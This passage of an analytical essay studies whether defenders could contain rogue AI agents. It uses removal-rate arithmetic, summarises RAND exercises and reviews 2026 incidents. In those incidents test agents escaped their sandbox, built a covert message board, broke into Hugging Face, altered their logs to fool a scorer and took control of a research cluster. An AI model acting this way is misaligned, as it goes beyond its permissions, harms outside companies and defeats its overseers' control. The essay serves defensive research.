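Rogue agents would need computing power, money and network access, and other people control most of these. The strongest models run on expensive chips, many of them in large data centres whose owners can cut off a customer. Banks and cloud companies can check who is paying. A drug courier can carry a valuable load in a suitcase, but a powerful AI model needs hardware it can run on continuously.

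Developers can also make the first copy hard to steal. The weights of the most advanced models often take up terabytes. If a data centre allowed only 10 gigabytes a day to leave the machines that store a one-terabyte model, copying the model out would take 100 days. Such a cap wouldn't help with an open-weight model, which anyone can already download.

Running costs could stop a rogue population from growing. If 1,000 agents each used as much computing every day as one of AISI's long runs, they would need about $17 million a year to run on GLM-5.2 but only about $430,000 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the prices above. Financial controls would be much more effective against agents that need the better model. Agents on hijacked machines wouldn't pay these bills, but the supply of suitable machines would still limit them.

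Defenders also have an advantage that police rarely have, because a software company that fixes a flaw can send the fix to every customer at once. This resembles the change in Britain's household gas supply. But many small utilities, hospitals and other organisations install fixes slowly. A fix that only some customers have installed is more like Britain's steering locks, which at first protected only new cars.

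Protecting targets also works regardless of which model is attacking. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if defenders could stop even a superintelligent AI when it tried to cause harm, open models would no longer threaten human survival. That would solve the substitution problem, but the defences would have to meet a very high standard.

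Defenders can use AI as well, and they can run it openly in large data centres while rogue agents have to find computing power wherever they can. The online essay *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes the argument that AIs on humanity's side could fight just as hard as rogue ones, so the larger force should win. Its author is sceptical because the argument assumes that people can build perfectly loyal AIs that never create a disloyal one. Defenders also need more reliable AI than attackers do, because an attacker can ignore an AI's failures but a hospital can't let one shut down the wrong machine.

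Finally, defenders may not need to remove every copy. Police have never eliminated cybercrime, but they keep it at a level that most businesses can survive. The same goal would be reasonable if rogue agents mainly stole computing power, but not if a few of them could cause a catastrophe, as a few hijackings can.

### How many copies defenders have to remove

Whether the number of rogue copies falls or grows depends on how quickly defenders remove them. Suppose 1,000 copies are running, and each day defenders remove some of them and the survivors then double. Removing 60% leaves 400, which become 800, while removing 40% leaves 600, which become 1,200. The table shows what happens if this continues.

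| Removed each day | After 1 day | After 10 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 800 | 107 | 1 |
| 55% | 900 | 349 | 42 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 45% | 1,100 | 2,594 | 17,449 |
| 40% | 1,200 | 6,192 | 237,376 |

In general, if the survivors multiply by *g* each day and defenders remove a share *q*, the population shrinks when

*q* > 1 − 1/*g*

With daily doubling, *g* is 2 and defenders have to remove more than half. If the survivors quadrupled each day, defenders would have to remove more than three-quarters.

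Small differences near the threshold have very large effects, whereas even doubling the seizure rate for cocaine might barely change its street price. This is because the rogue AI in the example has no fixed demand to satisfy, and when defenders remove a copy early, they also prevent all the copies it would have made.

Equivalently, if every copy has the same chance of removal at any moment, the population shrinks when the average copy survives for less than about 1.44 doubling times. That is about 35 hours if copies double every day, and 87 minutes if they double every hour. Like the share of time a smuggling route stays open, the outcome depends on how fast each side acts relative to the other.

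Defenders could lose this race because their capacity is limited. A team that can remove 6,000 copies a day would remove 60% of a population of 10,000 in one day, but only 6% of a population of 100,000. The model of Mexican cartels has a similar limit on arrests. Automated removal would avoid this limit, but only on machines where defenders have permission to use it.

Patching can make removal succeed where removal alone would fail. Suppose defenders remove only 40% of copies a day but also fix half of the machines that copies could move to. If each surviving copy then makes an average of half a new copy a day instead of one, 1,000 copies fall to 600 and grow back to 900, rather than 1,200. Vaccination works in a similar way, by leaving an infection fewer people to spread to.

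The example assumes that defenders are equally likely to find every copy. They probably wouldn't be, in which case an average removal rate can be badly misleading. Suppose 950 copies are on monitored machines and 50 are on unmonitored ones. Each day, defenders remove 60% of the first group and none of the second, and new copies stay in the same group as the copies that made them.

| Day | Monitored machines | Unmonitored machines | Total |
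|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 760 | 100 | 860 |
| 2 | 608 | 200 | 808 |
| 3 | 486 | 400 | 886 |
| 5 | 311 | 1,600 | 1,911 |

The total falls for two days, which looks like success, and then rises quickly. Crackdowns leave the most careful traffickers in business through the same kind of selection. In reality, some new copies would land on monitored machines, which would slow the rebound.

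Other omitted factors favour the defenders. No population can double forever, because suitable machines run out. A small population might also fail to grow if its agents depend on each other. Biologists call this an Allee effect: animals that need company to breed or hunt die out below a certain number. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) argues that collaboration creates a population threshold for takeoff among AI agents. If so, defenders who pushed the population below the threshold wouldn't have to find every copy, but they would be in serious trouble if the population rose above it.

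### What the two sides disagree about

Optimists and pessimists mostly accept the same arithmetic but disagree about how quickly defenders detect copies, how quickly agents replace them, and how good the agents' second choice is when defenders block the first.

Detection is the hardest of these to estimate in advance, because defenders can count only the copies they find. Researchers could measure it by releasing harmless test programs on machines whose owners agree and recording how long security teams take to notice them. A high detection rate on large companies' networks would be encouraging but incomplete evidence, since agents could concentrate on small organisations with no security staff.

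To replace a lost copy, a rogue AI needs access to a machine powerful enough to run a new one. If suitable machines are scarce, the number of copies could take weeks to double, even though copying takes minutes. Cheaper and smaller models would shorten this time, because more machines could run them.

Defenders who close a flaw need to know whether the agents have another one that works nearly as well, and those who shut down a model need to know how much less capable the agents' next-best model is. AISI's tests can be used to roughly estimate the gap between models, but not between flaws. A new AI model that is good at finding flaws could help either side, depending on whether defenders fix the flaws before agents use them.

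Kill switches could make much of this dispute irrelevant, if they work. A kill switch is a built-in way to disable a system, and people have used them to stop malicious software, including WannaCry in 2017. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are building kill switches, but that researchers don't know whether humans could stop a system designed to evade the switches. A kill switch also has to be secure against outsiders, who could otherwise use it to disable an AI that people depend on.

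### RAND's robot insurgency exercise

Defenders have to recognise rogue agents before they can remove them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise on this problem at RAND, in which participants played senior US national security officials advising the president.

They first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. One week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and spread around the world, and were taking over factories.

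Participants wanted different responses depending on who they thought was responsible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly do both, so wrongly blaming China in the first week could alienate the country whose help it would need most, while the agents kept spreading.

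Participants found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that attackers might have entered. But they thought the US government had little ability to shut down selected machines without help from the companies that make and run them, many of which are abroad.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) draws a related distinction between accidents and AI systems that actively resist control. It recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents and gradually stronger measures for systems that resist. This is sensible, but the two may look alike in the first few hours. Circuit breakers have the advantage of being able to act before anyone has determined which is happening.

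Many of RAND's participants thought that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. This is weak evidence for the pessimists, because the scenario began after the agents had spread worldwide and so didn't test whether defenders could have stopped them earlier. The 50 participants were split into four groups, two-thirds were analysts rather than current or former officials, and each session lasted only two hours. The exercise is more useful for showing what officials would need to know than for predicting who would win.

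### Nuclear pulses, internet shutdowns and AI that hunts AI

If ordinary measures failed, a government might consider extreme ones. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assesses three such measures that the United States could conceivably carry out quickly and alone. He assumes that the rogue AI is spreading around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat.

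The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Nobody knows how much equipment this would destroy, since buildings weaken the pulse. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. The attack would also wreck the power and communications that people would need to fight whatever remained of the AI.

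A global internet shutdown would do less physical damage but is probably impossible to complete. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. A partial shutdown might slow the AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate, but it would leave existing copies running. People would then have to remove those copies without the internet to organise the work.

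Vermeer thinks using AI against AI is relatively more likely to succeed, though still highly speculative. He considers "digital vermin", which would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer AI", which would search for the rogue AI and remove it.

In the copy example, a hunter that raised daily removal from 40% to 60% would turn rapid growth into decline. Its owners could also give it whole data centres, and so far more computing power than its target. But Vermeer points out that a hunter may need as much independence as the rogue AI to compete with it, and more independence makes a hunter harder to control. If it escaped control, defenders would face two rogue populations. Both versions would also have to enter machines without the owners' consent, which law-bound defenders normally can't do.

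Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has already spread worldwide, so governments should plan together before a crisis and concentrate on preventing one. He is convincing about the technical options he examined, but he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres or separating networks, which are central to the optimists' case. His pessimism therefore applies much less to a rogue AI that defenders discover while it is still running on a few hundred machines.

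## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about speed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Days earlier, OpenAI had cut off the agents' unauthorised internet access, but they had found another way out. The formula for how long a smuggling route stays open uses a response time and a replacement time, and this incident provides both for AI agents.

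OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It intended the agents to work alone and offline, but some of them turned a shared service that supplied software packages into an unsanctioned message board. The table gives the main dates, in UTC, from OpenAI's August technical report and from an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI.

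| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the shared service |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff let the test continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident and takes the service offline |
| July 6 | A rebuilt service comes online, without the old message board |
| July 7 | Testing resumes, with the first agents starting at about 21:00 |
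| July 8 | Agents regain internet access at 00:06 and have a new board by 16:01 |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 13 | Hugging Face shuts them out |
| July 19 | An alert comes at 12:03, and OpenAI begins stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| July 20 | OpenAI blocks the test completely and links its agents to the attack |

### How long each side took

The second route to the internet stayed open for 11.7 days, from the first minutes of July 8 until OpenAI began stopping the tests. The agents' replacement time depends on the starting point used to measure it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the rebuild under July 8, but the log in the technical report dates it to early on July 6.

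| Clock starts when | Internet regained after | Share of time open | New board after | Share of time open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rebuilt service comes online | 47 hours | 86% | 63 hours | 81% |
| Testing resumes | 3 hours | 99% | 19 hours | 93% |

The agents replaced both the internet route and the board within a day of testing resuming. Even if they took the full day, the share is still at least 92%. Counting from when testing resumed is the better way to measure how quickly agents find a way out once they are running. Counting from the earlier starting point measures how long OpenAI's repairs held, but the repairs were under little pressure while the tests were paused.

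All of these figures come from one closure and one replacement, which is too few to estimate a useful margin of error. The next fix might have held for a month or failed in an hour. The evidence for most of the response time also comes from OpenAI's own account, because Wijk and colleagues examined almost nothing from before July 7 or after July 13.

The first route had stayed open even longer, for about 40 days, although OpenAI staff had noticed it. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. The staff who investigated the alert on June 27 traced it to agents using the board, and advised that the test didn't need to stop. The leaders of the July 5 response did not understand the board's significance, and OpenAI erased the board only as a side effect of the rebuild. Faster monitoring alone would have done little to shorten this delay.

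### Why the agents found another route so quickly

OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the new tests, and only one had to succeed. Suppose that a single agent would need 1,000 days on average to find a way out, with the same chance of success every day. If 10,000 agents search independently, the average wait for the first success is

1,000 days / 10,000 = 0.1 days, or 2.4 hours

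With 100 agents, the replacement time would be ten days. The numbers are invented, but they show that replacement time can be short even if every agent is slow. A company can respond by running fewer agents until it has tested a fix, an option police don't have.

The agents seem to have searched independently at first. One agent started the main board about five hours after the first new board appeared, without knowing that the earlier board existed. Discoveries then spread quickly. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the main board. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Wijk and colleagues. Of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack, over 90% took part.

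Unlike Kenney's compartmented trafficking cells, these agents shared what they found almost immediately, and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. But they shared it on a board that OpenAI could read, and investigators later used their messages to reconstruct most of what had happened. Agents hiding from a pursuer would face the trade-off that Shapiro describes in covert groups.

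Some of what the agents had learned survived the erasure of the board. The model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack was trained while the old board and the first internet route were available. OpenAI found that, during one of the model's training runs, attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common and unauthorised data sharing between agents rose sharply. The model was rewarded for some of this behaviour, so it learned from successful cheating rather than from enforcement. Nothing suggests that the July 5 closure itself made the new agents more skilled, as the view that pressure trains the adversary would require.

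### Agents that were not fleeing anyone

The agents were trying to raise their test scores. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Many agents had found the answers by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had found them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how that program worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how agents found their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

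Some agents also altered the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small tests of this in about 7% of the transcripts, and the reasoning they saw was always about fooling the automated scorer, not people. Agents trying to hide from OpenAI's security staff might have stayed undetected for longer than the measured 11.7 days. On the other hand, a security team that knew it was facing a group of cooperating agents would have checked whether the board had returned.

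OpenAI, the defender, also supplied the new agents by restarting the tests and providing the computing power, whereas traffickers have to find their own couriers after a drug seizure. The incident therefore shows how quickly agents can replace a route, but it shows very little about how quickly a rogue AI could replace deleted copies of itself, which determines whether the number of copies grows or shrinks.

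The attack also faded when agents disappeared. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once, and investigators could not establish why. All 11 agents they identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that morning. Activity against Hugging Face fell well before the company shut out the remaining agents. This was an accidental test of removing a network's leaders and many of its members together, and the network did not recover its earlier level of activity in the following two days. It isn't a clean test, because the attack had also failed to produce the clues the agents were looking for.

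When Hugging Face shut them out, the remaining agents showed little sign of recognising that anyone was pursuing them. One reported to the board that an access key had stopped working. Another assumed the failure meant the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered.

Agents then gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters on July 19. The lockout probably didn't displace them to this target, because agents had been attacking OpenAI's systems since July 9. In the later break-in, agents running on a different unreleased model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind, which shows that knowledge can outlast the agents that produced it.

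### A second escape in September

OpenAI tightened its controls after July. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes closer monitoring, stronger isolation of test environments and stricter security standards for training. OpenAI says the work required substantial engineering and delayed its research.

On September 20 an agent in a training run got past the new network restrictions. Its task was to identify a person from clues in a blog post, with only a stored copy of the web to search. When the permitted searches failed, the agent tried to reach a public chatbot directly, but the system blocked the attempt. The agent then found a gap in the restrictions, got one test answer from the chatbot, and sent it 18 more questions.

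According to OpenAI's own report, as covered in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the escape, and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

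After a short pause, OpenAI resumed this training and internal use on October 1, with no internet access for frontier model training, according to Singh's Reuters report of October 23, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Singh dates the escape that led to the pause to September 2, which conflicts with the earlier account. Singh also reports that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and that METR and Redwood had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

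The two escapes differ greatly in scale. In July, hundreds of agents broke into another company, while in September one agent asked a chatbot questions. The new controls may partly explain the smaller scale in September, since the agent's first attempts failed and an alert reached a reviewer. But the September task was also unrelated to hacking, and the agent never found a message board of others' discoveries. The roughly two months between the incidents are a poor measure of replacement time, because OpenAI had stopped much of its training for part of that period.

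The September agent escaped even though its training penalised this kind of behaviour, as OpenAI pointed out. A penalty can make such attempts rarer without eliminating them, so with enough agents some will still occur.

### What each side of the dispute can claim

Pessimists can point out that OpenAI took 11.7 days to respond even though it had legal authority over the machines, direct access to the records and the power to switch everything off. A defender chasing agents across other people's computers would have none of these advantages. Once they could run commands on Hugging Face's servers, the agents took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access across several server groups. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

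Replacement times may also be getting shorter. In a separate test, OpenAI told a model to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system. The model took an hour to find a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly. A single agent found the flaw, so the number of agents can't explain the speed.

Even within a single company, OpenAI took over a week to find every copy of the models. It began stopping the tests less than six hours after the July 19 alert and had blocked them completely by the next day, which optimists can cite as evidence that the slow part was recognising the problem. But it did not shut down the work involving that family of models until July 23, and staff found one more version still running on July 29.

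Hugging Face responded much faster. Its staff used an open-weight model to help them and stopped the attack two days after they noticed it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Nobody knew yet whose agents they were, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face still didn't know when it disclosed the attack on July 16. In RAND's exercise, officials' choices depended on identifying the attacker, but a company that only needs to protect its own servers can act before it knows who the attacker is.

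OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging dangerous activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the work. If OpenAI took one hour to respond and agents took three hours to replace a closed route, a route would be open 25% of the time, compared with 99% in July. If agents took only one hour, it would be open 50% of the time. But the 30-minute limits are only targets, and the September response missed them even with the new monitoring.

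A fast response could matter more than these percentages suggest. In July the agents first broke into Hugging Face just over three days after regaining internet access. If OpenAI had closed each route within an hour and erased what the agents had learned, the agents would have had to start again every time and might never have got that far. But repeated closures would delay them much less if they could save their progress elsewhere, as they did when they stored files with outside services.

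Defenders in OpenAI's position can also reduce the motive for attacks by removing impossible tasks or giving agents a way to report that they are stuck. Police can rarely reduce the demand for drugs. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents ran with the instructions and software it uses for customers. OpenAI designed that test after the incident, so the result may not carry over to situations nobody has anticipated.

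Controlled trials could give better estimates than another accident would. Researchers could close one flaw at a time in an isolated copy of a company's systems, restart different numbers of agents, and record how long they take to find another way out. Repeating this many times would show whether each fix holds longer than the last, which a list of newly found vulnerabilities cannot show.
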